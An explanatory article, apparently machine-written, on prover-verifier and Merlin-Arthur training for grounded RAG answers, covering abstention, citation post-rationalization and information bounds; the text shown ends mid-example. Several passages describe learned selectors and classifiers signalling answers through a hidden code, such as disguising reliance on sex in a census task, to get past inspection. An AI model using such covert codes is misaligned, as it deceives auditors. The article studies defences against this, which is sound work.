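# Prover-verifier training for grounded and checkable model answers

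## What makes an answer grounded or checkable, and what is a prover-verifier scheme?

In a prover-verifier scheme, one party, the prover, supplies evidence or an argument for an answer, and another, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. The verifier is often weaker than the prover and could not have found the answer alone, but it may still be able to tell good support from bad. Complexity theorists devised such schemes in the 1980s to study which mathematical claims a limited computer can check. Machine-learning researchers have since adapted them to train neural networks, including large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Some of this work aims to train models to answer from the documents they are given and abstain when those documents do not settle the question. The rest aims to train models to show reasoning that a person or a smaller model can check.

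### Answering from documents

Training fixes an LLM's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the model has no stored answer to questions about last week's news or a firm's private contracts. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches an archive for passages related to the question and a language model (the generator) writes an answer with those passages in its input.

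*Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's post for the AI company Aleph Alpha, gives an invented example of how this goes wrong. A buyer discovers a defect in a delivery and reports it to the supplier in a signed letter 15 working days later. The contract allows ten working days, so the notice is late. But suppose the retriever misses the ten-day clause and returns a neighbouring one, which requires notice in writing. The letter meets that requirement, so a model that applies the only rule it was given answers that the notice is in time. The retrieved text is enough to show that this answer is unsupported, because judging lateness requires a deadline and the text contains none. The model should abstain, that is, say that the documents do not settle the question.

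*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a semantic search always returns its closest passages, even when the answer lies outside the archive, so the retrieval step gives no warning of such a gap. One of its examples asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and a second gives his year of birth. If the second is replaced with a passage about an award the film won, the set is just as long and still on topic, but it no longer contains the answer. Chen and colleagues gave 12 generators 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The generators still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases. They also refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones, so making them more cautious in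 general would not have fixed the problem.

Those generators were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the leading models of the time also abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. RAG is meant to cause part of that drop, since the text often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the text did not contain it.

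### True, grounded and checkable

An answer is true if it matches the facts. It is grounded if it follows from the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are true. It is checkable if its support lets a given verifier accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

The contract shows that being grounded and being true are different properties. Suppose a later amendment extended the ten days to twenty, but the retriever returned only the original text. "The notice is too late" would then be grounded but false. If the ten-day limit does apply but the model sees only the clause about writing, it might guess "too late" and give a true answer that isn't grounded. Training for grounding does nothing about bad sources. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026) concede in *Bounding Hallucinations*, the research paper behind Parcalabescu's post, that a model trained their way will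 treat misinformation in its documents as proof. Joren and colleagues accept the same limit by defining a text as sufficient context if some plausible answer follows from it, even a wrong one. They do so for a practical reason: a system in use has no answer key to compare with.

Checkability depends on who does the checking, and it doesn't require documents. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an LLM that tells a conference organiser that a long schedule has no conflicts. The organiser could ask for an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its claim, and a fluent explanation of a bad schedule is easy to write. The organiser could instead pick one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compare it with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check exposes it with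 probability at least 1/J, however the LLM answers. With 50 requirements that may be only 2%, which is weak evidence, but its strength is known and the organiser can make more checks. Zhang and colleagues add that a check that is easy for an algorithm can still be hard for a tired or inexpert person, so the same answer may be checkable for one reader and not for another.

### What accuracy and citations leave open

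A model can reach a right answer by reading the retrieved text, by recalling the fact from its training data, or by using a cue that happens to correlate with the answer. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these. Joren and colleagues found that leading models gave correct answers in 35–62% of the cases where the context was insufficient. When they examined such cases by hand, they found that some were yes-or-no questions, which a blind guess gets right half the time, and others offered a choice between two bands. In other cases, the context supplied some of the facts needed and the model filled in the rest. For example, the context might list a film's actresses but not the television role the question asked about. Joren and colleagues think that memory explains most of the correct answers.

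This matters because people most need RAG for documents that the model has not memorised. As Parcalabescu remarks, a model may have memorised a public benchmark, but it cannot have memorised its users' files. The usual scoring makes the problem worse. A blank earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a point, so training for accuracy encourages guessing. Parcalabescu compares two systems that each get nine questions out of ten right. If the first gives no sign of which answer is wrong, someone has to check all ten. If the second abstains on the tenth, its nine answers are much more useful, even though it has no more knowledge than the first.

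Asking a model for a citation does not ensure that its answer came from the cited document, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. If a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that states the capital is Berlin, it may take the answer from the document, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then attach whichever document matches. The citation is the same in both cases, and it is correct in both because the document supports the statement. But it is faithful only in the first case, since Wallat and colleagues require a faithful citation's document to have had a causal effect on the statement. They call the second case post-rationalization.

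To look for it, they had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then added a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and ran the model again. The model now cited that document for the phrase in 57% of cases if it had previously judged the document relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases if the document was random.

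These numbers are hard to interpret because Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the citation moved to the plot summary. The model stopped citing the Ledger article even though it was still in the context and stated the fact outright, while the planted words gave the plot summary at most slight support. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% to 15% of citations moved in this way, and on a fourth set, drawn from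 the web, 2.9% did. I think these lower figures are a better guide than Wallat and colleagues' higher one, which comes from a different model and a looser design.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The agents' citations followed the planted words about as often as the original model's did. The experiment could have detected a change of roughly seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. If a citation moves in this test, it was not tracking the source of the answer, but a citation that stays put may still be a post-rationalization.

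### Provers and verifiers

A more direct approach is to vary the support and observe how the judge responds. The theory for this comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. László Babai introduced a close relative the same year. In his version, Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, tries to convince Arthur, an ordinary computer that can toss coins and has no reason to trust Merlin.

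A weak verifier can check a claim beyond its own abilities. Suppose a taster claims to be able to tell two wines apart, but a sceptic can't taste any difference. The sceptic secretly tosses a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asks the taster which it is. A taster who can tell them apart will always answer correctly, while one who can't has to guess and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

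Such a protocol must be complete and sound. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) restates the standard definition for Arthur-Merlin protocols, in which Arthur is the verifier. Completeness means that for every true statement, some prover makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that for a false statement, no prover can make Arthur accept with probability above 1/3. The exact thresholds matter little, because Arthur can repeat the protocol and take the majority verdict, which drives both error probabilities towards zero.

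Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by what the prover and verifier are allowed to do. The verifier must always finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In NP, the prover sends a single written certificate, which the verifier checks without randomness. For example, a conflict-free schedule may be very hard to find but is easy to check. In MA (Merlin-Arthur), the prover also sends only one message, but the verifier may use randomness to check it and may err with small probability. In IP (interactive proof), the two exchange many messages, and the verifier can choose each question using randomness and the prover's earlier answers. The extra messages appear to help a great deal, because IP contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

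Language models fit these definitions loosely. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one to judge them. They liken their setup to NP, since the prover gives the verifier a single written solution, and note that further exchanges would bring it closer to interactive proofs. Their verifier is a neural network that can make any kind of mistake, so researchers measure completeness and soundness as rates. Completeness is how often the verifier reaches the right answer when an honest prover helps it, and soundness is how often it avoids accepting or giving a wrong answer when an adversarial prover tries to mislead it.

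A measured rate is a weaker guarantee than classical soundness, because it covers only the adversaries that someone built and ran, rather than every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues restrict their formal definition to adversaries from the same family of models as the honest prover, and their experiments to attacks with a limited amount of optimization. A verifier that withstands those attacks may still be fooled by a stronger one.

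### Why the scheme needs an adversary

A verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness, so a helpful prover alone cannot teach it to discriminate. (A verifier that rejects everything has perfect soundness, which is why an adversary alone won't do either.)

A helpful prover can also leave a classifier relying on the wrong feature, a less obvious problem that Parcalabescu explains with photographs. If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can score perfectly by looking only at the ground. More photographs of the same kind won't correct this, because the cows and the grass always appear together. A helpful prover that may show only part of each picture could show the grass and get the right answer every time. An adversarial prover can show the grass without the cow, and the classifier loses if it still answers "cow".

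In the supplier contract, the adversary likewise deletes the ten-day clause and leaves the clause about writing, while the helpful prover keeps the ten-day clause and cuts the text around it. The verifier gets no label showing who prepared the text. If it always answers, it fails on the adversary's version, and if it always abstains, it fails on the helpful prover's. To do well on both, it has to base its choice on whether the deciding evidence is there.

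### Measuring dependence in bits

Completeness and soundness are percentages, and some of the theory converts them into amounts of information. The unit is the bit, and the basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has p = 0.5 and an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that comes up "wrong" 5% of the time has an entropy of 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bit. This is well above 0.05 because anyone who relies on the coin still doesn't know which toss will be wrong.

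Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. An adviser who is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct, leaves 0.29 bit of uncertainty and so provides 0.71 bit of information. An adviser who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bit, one who is right 75% of the time provides 0.19, and one who is right half the time provides none. (An adviser who is always wrong provides the full bit, since the listener can reverse the advice.) Deiseroth and colleagues use mutual information to set a lower bound on how much the selected evidence reveals about the right answer.

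### Which player is the deployed model

When a developer releases a model trained in one of these schemes, the assurance it provides depends on whether it was the prover or the verifier during training.

In Merlin-Arthur training, the deployed model is Arthur, which verifies documents. Merlin, the helpful prover, and Morgana, the adversarial one, exist only during training and testing. In the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues, the deployed model is the prover. A smaller model judges its solutions during training, and a human reader judges them afterwards. Models are also provers in debate, where two of them argue for opposing answers before a judge, and in the review that Zhang and colleagues propose, where a person questions an LLM about an answer it has already given.

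Soundness therefore describes different parties in the two cases. High soundness for Arthur means that the deployed model seldom gives a wrong answer when the adversary has removed the evidence. The user gets an answer or an abstention, with no argument to inspect. In a prover-verifier game, high soundness describes the verifier used in training. The person who later reads the model's solutions is a different verifier and may be easier to fool.

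## How does the Merlin-Arthur scheme bound what the evidence says about the answer?

The Merlin-Arthur scheme grew out of earlier attempts to make a neural network show the evidence for its answers. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) split a text classifier into two networks. A selector picks a few words from a text, and a second network predicts the answer from those words alone. Given a beer review, the selector might pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the second network would use that phrase to predict five stars for appearance.

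The selector is trained without labels for which words to pick. Training minimises the prediction error plus two penalties, one for each selected word and one for each switch between selected and unselected words. The selector therefore learns to pick a few short phrases that are enough for the prediction. Lei and colleagues checked its choices against 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. For the appearance rating, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences about appearance. Although the second network sees only the selected words, a good prediction doesn't guarantee that those words are informative.

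### How a selector and a classifier can cheat

A classifier can predict the answer accurately from selected words that aren't themselves evidence for it, because the selector reads the whole text and can use its choice of words as a signal. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which the selector picks a comma from every negative review and a full stop from every positive one. The classifier learns this code and makes almost no mistakes, although both kinds of review are full of commas and full stops.

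Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained Lei and colleagues' model to classify beer reviews as positive or negative. Most reviews of a beer's appearance start with its colour, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The model reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full review, so this code did not work well on new reviews. A code that worked better on new reviews would not have lowered the accuracy in this way.

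*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Merlin, the selector, shows Arthur a patch of sea if the picture is of a boat and a patch of sky if it is of an island, and Arthur classifies every picture correctly. But someone who found a patch of sea without knowing Merlin had chosen it would learn nothing about whether the picture showed a boat.

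### How an adversary breaks the code

The scheme also includes Morgana, who picks a patch too but wants Arthur to name the wrong class. Given a picture of a boat, Morgana shows the sky, and Arthur follows the code and answers "island". Given an island, she shows the sea, and Arthur answers "boat". Arthur doesn't know who chose a patch, so he can avoid these errors only by answering "don't know" to any bare patch of sea or sky. But then he also abstains when Merlin shows one, and the code stops working. Merlin does better by showing something that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as the boat's hull.

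Chang and colleagues introduced an adversary of this kind for text. For the class of positive reviews, a helpful selector picks words from positive reviews, an adversary picks words from negative reviews, and a classifier predicts which kind of review the words came from. The adversary is trained to make the classifier predict "positive", but it can only pick words that its own reviews contain. Suppose (with invented numbers) that commas appear in 95% of reviews of both kinds, while "delicious" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 3% of negative ones. If the helpful selector picks commas, the adversary can pick them just as often, and the classifier can do no better than chance. If the helpful selector picks "delicious" whenever it occurs, the adversary can match it in only 3% of reviews. The classifier can then be 30/33, or 91%, confident that a review showing this word is positive. The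 helpful selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

This worked fairly well in tests. On Amazon book reviews, 68.7% of the words that Chang and colleagues' selector picked were in the relevant passages, compared with 55.1% for Lei and colleagues' method. On beer aroma, Chang and colleagues' selector did worse, at 50.3% compared with 70.5%.

Wäldchen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the proof behind the method. The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class, which is not how people write. It also applies only to perfect players, so it gives no number for how informative the selections of real, imperfect networks are.

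### From precision to bits

Wäldchen and colleagues set out to provide that number. In their formal setup, every input x belongs to one of two classes, c(x). A feature is any part of an input, such as a set of pixels. Merlin and Morgana are feature selectors, which means that each takes an input and returns one of its features. Arthur takes a feature and returns one of the two classes or "don't know". Two error rates describe how well this goes:

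- ε_c, the completeness error, is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's feature. "Don't know" counts as a failure.
- ε_s, the soundness error, is how often Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's feature. "Don't know" counts as a success, and so does the right class.

Both are rates for the worse of the two classes, so Arthur can't do well on average by giving up on one of them.

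The Merlin-Arthur scheme is meant to bound average precision. Merlin chooses a feature from a randomly drawn input, and a second input is then drawn at random from all those that contain the same feature. Average precision is the probability that the two inputs belong to the same class. For Merlin's patches of sea and sky, it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The scheme uses a game because counting how often each feature occurs in each class doesn't work for realistic photographs, where a feature large enough to reveal the class will probably occur only once in the whole dataset. One could instead build a statistical model of the data, but would then have to trust that model. Completeness and soundness are easy to measure on a test set.

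Precision converts into information through the entropy function H introduced earlier. Here it is the drop in uncertainty about the class once one knows that the input contains the feature. (Textbook mutual information would also average over the inputs that lack the feature, which would make any rare feature look almost worthless.) Averaged over the features that Merlin chooses,

information ≥ H(class) − H(average precision).

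This is an inequality because the entropy curve is concave, so the average entropy across features is at most the entropy of their average precision. With balanced classes, an average precision of 1 guarantees one full bit of information about the class, and 0.5 guarantees none.

Some features can have low precision even when the average is high. If average precision is 0.90, Wäldchen and colleagues' result for individual features guarantees only that at least half of the features Merlin chooses have a precision of 0.80 or more.

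### The bound for perfect players

The first theorem fixes Merlin's strategy and assumes that Arthur plays as well as possible against the strongest Morgana. An input is a failure if Arthur doesn't get the right class from Merlin's feature, or if Morgana can get Arthur to name the wrong one. The share of inputs that are failures is ε_M. Under these conditions, one can remove a share ε_M of the data so that, on what remains, Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1 and leave no uncertainty about the class.

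The proof considers only the inputs that are not failures. Suppose two of them, x and y, belong to different classes, and x contains the feature Merlin chooses for y. Arthur must name y's class when he sees this feature, because otherwise y would be a failure. But Morgana could then show him the same feature from x, and he would name the wrong class. That would make x a failure, which contradicts the assumption, so no such pair exists.

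A perfect Morgana has to try every feature, which is possible only for small inputs. If the players may show seven of a census record's 14 attributes, there are 3,432 combinations.

Precision over the whole dataset is not guaranteed to be at least 1 − ε_M, although such a guarantee would be simpler. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with an unusual set of 14 pictures. The "fish" class has six pictures of a different fish each and one picture of six different fruits. The "fruit" class has six pictures of one of those fruits each and one picture of all six fish.

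Merlin shows a fish for the fish class and a fruit for the fruit class, and Arthur names the class accordingly. This fails only on the two crowded pictures, where Merlin has nothing suitable to show and Morgana has six ways to fool Arthur, so the failure rate is 2/14, or 1/7. But each fish, such as the trout, appears in exactly two pictures, alone in the fish class and with the other five fish in the fruit class. Its precision is therefore 0.5, which means it carries no information about the class. The theorem still holds, because removing the two crowded pictures leaves 12, and among those the trout does determine the class.

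The same pictures defeat some other schemes. Yu and colleagues proposed giving the unselected part of the input to a second classifier and penalising the selector if that classifier does well. When Merlin takes the only fish out of a picture, the second classifier has nothing left to work with, so the scheme finds no fault with the fish. (Wäldchen and colleagues have a separate counterexample for debate.)

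### The bound for imperfect players

The second theorem covers the whole dataset and lets all three players make mistakes:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

**κ, the asymmetric feature correlation,** measures how closely a dataset resembles the fish and fruit example. It is calculated for a set of features, such as the six fish, using only pictures that contain at least one of them. The fruit class has one such picture, which contains the trout, so the trout's rate there is 1. The fish class has six, one of which contains the trout, so its rate there is 1/6. The ratio of these rates is 6. The full definition averages this ratio over the inputs of a class, using the feature with the highest ratio in each input, and then takes the largest average over both classes and all possible sets of features. This also gives 6 for the fish and fruit. The smallest possible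 value of κ is 1.

The **relative success rate, α,** compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. It is the lower of two ratios, one for each class. Each ratio is the rate at which Morgana convinces Arthur of the class on inputs from the other class, divided by the rate at which Merlin convinces him of it on inputs that belong to it. Both rates cover only inputs that contain some feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of that class. Morgana only has to be about as good as Merlin at finding the features that Merlin uses, not perfect.

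**B, the class imbalance,** is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

If the classes are equally large, the formula follows from how often the features that Merlin uses successfully for one class occur in each class. At least 1 − ε_c of that class contains one of these features, because Merlin succeeds that often. The features must be rare in the other class, because Morgana could fool Arthur by showing one wherever it occurs there. If Morgana always found it, at most ε_s of the other class would contain one. A weaker Morgana can miss some, which raises that limit to ε_s/α, so the ratio of the second share to the first is at most (ε_s/α)/(1 − ε_c).

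This describes the whole set of features, and κ limits how much worse a typical single feature can be. The odds that an input with such a feature belongs to the wrong class are therefore at most (κ/α)ε_s/(1 − ε_c). Odds of t correspond to a probability of t/(1 + t), which gives the fraction in the formula. The separate ε_c term covers the inputs on which Merlin fails, where the proof treats the chosen features as worthless.

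In the fish and fruit example, both errors are 1/7, κ is 6, and α and B are 1. The bound is 1 − 1/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.5. If κ were wrongly set to 1, the formula would give a false guarantee of 0.71, which is above the true precision.

### What the numbers come to

Suppose both errors are 5% and κ, α and B are all 1. Precision is then at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90. As with the adviser who is right 90% of the time, Merlin's features therefore carry at least 0.53 bit of the 1 bit needed to determine the class. Even with error rates this low, the bound guarantees only slightly more than half of the information needed.

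The guarantee shrinks quickly as κ/α grows. With the same errors and balanced classes:

| κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bit |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 bit |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bit |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bit |

The guarantee disappears when κ/α reaches about 15.5. Unequal classes also reduce it. If one class is three times as large as the other, the guarantee in the first row drops to 0.34 bit, mainly because there is only 0.81 bit of uncertainty to start with.

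The error rates also have to be estimated from a finite test set. With 1,000 test examples per class, Wäldchen and colleagues' formula for sampling error adds about 0.047 to each measured error for 95% confidence. A measured error of 5% becomes about 9.7%, which lowers the guarantee from 0.53 to 0.29 bit. With 10,000 examples per class, the addition is about 0.015.

κ and α are harder to deal with, because there is no general way to measure them. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in a single input. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number doubles with every added pixel, so the ceiling is no help. They simply assume that κ is small. Their reasons are that Merlin and Arthur have to learn a strategy that still works on new data, and that a harmful set of features is probably hard to find even where one exists. The second reason is a conjecture.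 Whether κ and α stay near 1 when the players are language models is a further question.

A small α makes soundness look better than it is. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which each image of one class has k non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each has a partner in the other class that contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero ones. Merlin shows the k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 pixels for the second, and Arthur checks the sum or the count. The k pixels carry no information about the class, since both partners contain them. But to fool Arthur with them, Morgana would have to find k pixels in the second image that add up to s. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in general. A realistic Morgana would fail, and the classifier would appear almost perfectly sound when tested.

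This matters for one proposed use, in which an auditor tests a company's hiring classifier with the auditor's own Morgana. If the test shows high soundness, the auditor can inspect Merlin's features for attributes such as race or sex. But the result means little if the auditor's Morgana is a much weaker searcher than the company's Merlin.

### Two small experiments

The first experiment tested whether Merlin and Arthur could hide what they were doing. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to accept only men, using census records with 11 attributes, including sex. Merlin could show one attribute per person and was penalized for showing sex. The weight γ set how much errors on Morgana's features counted in Arthur's training relative to errors on Merlin's.

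With γ at 0, Merlin and Arthur developed a code in which Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate by sex without seeing it. With γ at 0.67 and soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex openly despite the same penalty. Under a heavier penalty Merlin hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about the level of guessing. Six standard methods for explaining a network offered no such protection. For each one, Wäldchen and colleagues could train an ordinary network that predicted sex with over 98% accuracy while the explanation gave sex little weight.

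They had left out marital status and relationship (husband or wife, for instance). When they put these back, Merlin could hide sex and still get 71% accuracy, mostly by showing relationship. This is consistent with the theory, since relationship is informative about sex. The adversary removes correlations that Merlin creates by choosing what to show, but it leaves those already in the data.

Parcalabescu's example of cows and camels shows that a shortcut can still score well under the bound. In Wäldchen and colleagues' game, Arthur loses to Morgana only by naming the wrong class. All the camels in the example stand on sand, so Morgana can never find grass in a picture of a camel. Arthur can therefore answer "cow" to a patch of grass without being wrong. Grass then counts as an excellent feature under the bound, which is correct for that dataset. Discouraging the shortcut requires Parcalabescu's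 stricter rule, which counts "cow" as a failure whenever the adversary has hidden the cow.

The second experiment compared the bound with measured precision. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Arthur had to tell 2 from 4 or 6 from 9 using only the pixels that a prover selected. These images are simple enough that many share the same small feature, so precision can be counted directly. For example, one of Merlin's features for a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s.

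The bound, with κ and α assumed to be of ordinary size, was always below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and much too low when he could show few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the digits. This is some evidence that the assumption is safe for digits, but digits are among the easiest cases, and Wäldchen and colleagues call for tests on other data.

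Merlin and Arthur were also trained on five digits without Morgana. As Merlin was allowed fewer pixels, the features became less informative, but Arthur's error rate stayed low. The missing information must have come from a code in Merlin's choice of pixels. With Morgana present and ε_s below 5%, Merlin could no longer use this code, and Arthur made more errors when the features were small.

### From pixels to concepts

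The method works badly on realistic images when the players exchange pixels. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Soundness was 96.3%, so Arthur was rarely fooled, but completeness was only 15.3%, meaning he seldom classified an image correctly from Merlin's evidence.

To fix this, they convert each image into a list of concepts before the game starts. For photographs they use CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image, with a fixed vocabulary of words taken from captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur sees only those. On CIFAR-100, soundness rose to 99.99% and completeness rose to 83.3%, slightly above the 81.5% of an ordinary image classifier (ResNet-50). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, completeness was 67.0%, compared with 76.0%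 for the ordinary classifier and 35.1% for the game played with pixels.

Turan and colleagues also tested for shortcuts, using computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of a cube, went with the right answer in training but not in the test. They compared their method with a similar concept-based classifier that had no adversary. When the cue was present throughout the training data, the adversary's effect was mixed. Test accuracy on the three-class version was 94.2% with the adversary and 95.0% without it, while on the seven-class version it was 92.2% with the adversary and 90.7% without it. When 5% of the training images lacked the cue, the adversary helped more clearly, raising three-class accuracy from 96.1% to 98.9%. This roughly fits the cows-on-grass example, since Morgana needs some counterexamples in the data.

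These results depend little on the information bound. To apply a two-class theorem to many classes, Turan and colleagues take each class in turn and treat all the others as the opposite class. They acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. Precision can't be measured by counting either, because CLIP's scores are continuous and the same combination of scores hardly ever recurs. They therefore treat the theory as the motivation for measuring completeness and soundness.

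Even with κ and α at 1, the bound would certify nothing for a typical CIFAR-100 class. There is only 0.08 bit of uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to one particular class out of 100, because the answer is nearly always no. The bound can certify part of that only if precision is above 0.99, which requires a completeness error below 1%, and the average error was 17%.

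## How is a language model trained to answer from documents with Merlin and Morgana?

Deiseroth and colleagues let Merlin and Morgana hide parts of the retrieved text directly. Text already comes in words and sentences, so it doesn't need to be converted into lists of concepts, as Turan and colleagues did with photographs. Arthur, the generator, gets a question and a context, which is the text the retriever found, and either answers or writes "Reject".

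Each prover is a short procedure, not a separate neural network, so Arthur is the only player that learns. The provers use Arthur's probabilities to decide what to hide, so their choices change during training as those probabilities change. The procedure needs a question, a context and the correct answer, but nobody has to mark which sentence contains the evidence.

### Choosing what to hide

Perfect players would try every possible selection of sentences, but a 40-sentence document has over a trillion possible selections. Even if Merlin had to hide exactly 24 sentences, the model would have to read the document about 63 billion times, once for each possible choice. Deiseroth and colleagues instead hide one sentence at a time, which takes only 40 readings.

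The procedure works on units, which can be sentences or tokens (words or pieces of words):

1. Hide one unit and have Arthur read the question and the rest of the context.
2. Record the probability that he gives the correct answer, p_true, and the probability that he abstains, p_reject.
3. Give the unit a Merlin score of p_true and a Morgana score of 1 − p_true − p_reject, which is the probability of a wrong answer.
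4. Restore the unit and repeat with the next one.
5. Build Merlin's context by hiding the 60% of units with the highest Merlin scores, and Morgana's by hiding the 60% with the highest Morgana scores.

A high Merlin score means that Arthur does well without the unit, so Merlin hides filler and distractions. Morgana hides the units whose absence causes Arthur to make mistakes. At this stage, the software feeds Arthur the text of the correct answer, then the word "Reject", and reads the probability it assigns to each, without having it write an answer.

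Both provers hide the same share, so 60% is a compromise. Parcalabescu explains that if the share is too small, Morgana may leave the decisive sentence in place, and if it is too large, Merlin has to hide that sentence along with the filler. She adds that the procedure can work out a separate share for each example.

### Hiding text through the attention mask

Deiseroth and colleagues hide a sentence from the model using AtMan (short for "attention manipulation"), a method that Aleph Alpha published in 2023. AtMan leaves the sentence in the text but stops the model from using it, instead of deleting it or replacing it with dots.

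In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each token gathers information from earlier tokens in a step called attention:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M_causal + M_hidden) V.

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the tokens, and d is the length of each row of K. The product QKᵀ/√d gives a score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much each token's row of V contributes to the output. Every such model includes M_causal, which adds minus infinity to the score of any later token. Since softmax raises e to the power of each score, that token's weight becomes zero. M_hidden does the same for the tokens that a prover hides.

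The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and no placeholder marks the hidden text, so Arthur can't learn to recognise one as a sign of missing evidence. Training went almost the same way when Deiseroth and colleagues replaced the hidden text with dots.

Hiding whole sentences rather than tokens also had little effect on accuracy, completeness or soundness, but Merlin's contexts kept the annotated evidence more often. Deiseroth and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller number of possible selections.

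### Where one-at-a-time hiding can fail

Scoring units separately works well when an answer needs two facts from different sentences, because hiding either one lowers the probability of the correct answer. It works less well when the document repeats a fact. If a contract gives the deadline in a clause and again in an annex, hiding only one barely changes that probability, so neither gets a high Morgana score and Morgana may leave one visible. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's selections agreed closely with an exhaustive search, but such a search is possible only for short documents or large units.

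Arthur's memory can also mislead the provers. If he already knows the answer, removing the decisive sentence may hardly change his probabilities, and the ranking then has little to do with the evidence. Merlin may even hide that sentence, as Deiseroth and colleagues saw in examples from untrained models and from models after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on questions with their correct answers). Training Arthur to answer from such a context would encourage him to answer without evidence, which the game is meant to prevent.

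### One contract through a training step

Suppose the supplier contract has five clauses. The buyer reported the defect after 15 working days, and the correct answer is "too late". The probabilities below are invented.

| Hidden clause | "Too late" (correct) | Abstain | "In time" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice must be in writing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Notice is due within ten working days | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
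| The supplier delivers to the warehouse | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Invoices are due within 30 days | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| The buyer must store goods in a dry place | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Merlin and Morgana each hide three of the five clauses, or 60 per cent. Merlin hides the clauses about writing, invoices and delivery, which have the highest values in the "too late" column. This leaves the ten-day limit and the storage rule. Morgana hides the ten-day limit, storage and delivery clauses, which have the highest values in the last column. This leaves the rule about writing, which the buyer's letter satisfies, and the invoice clause, whose 30-day period is unrelated to defects but could be mistaken for the relevant deadline.

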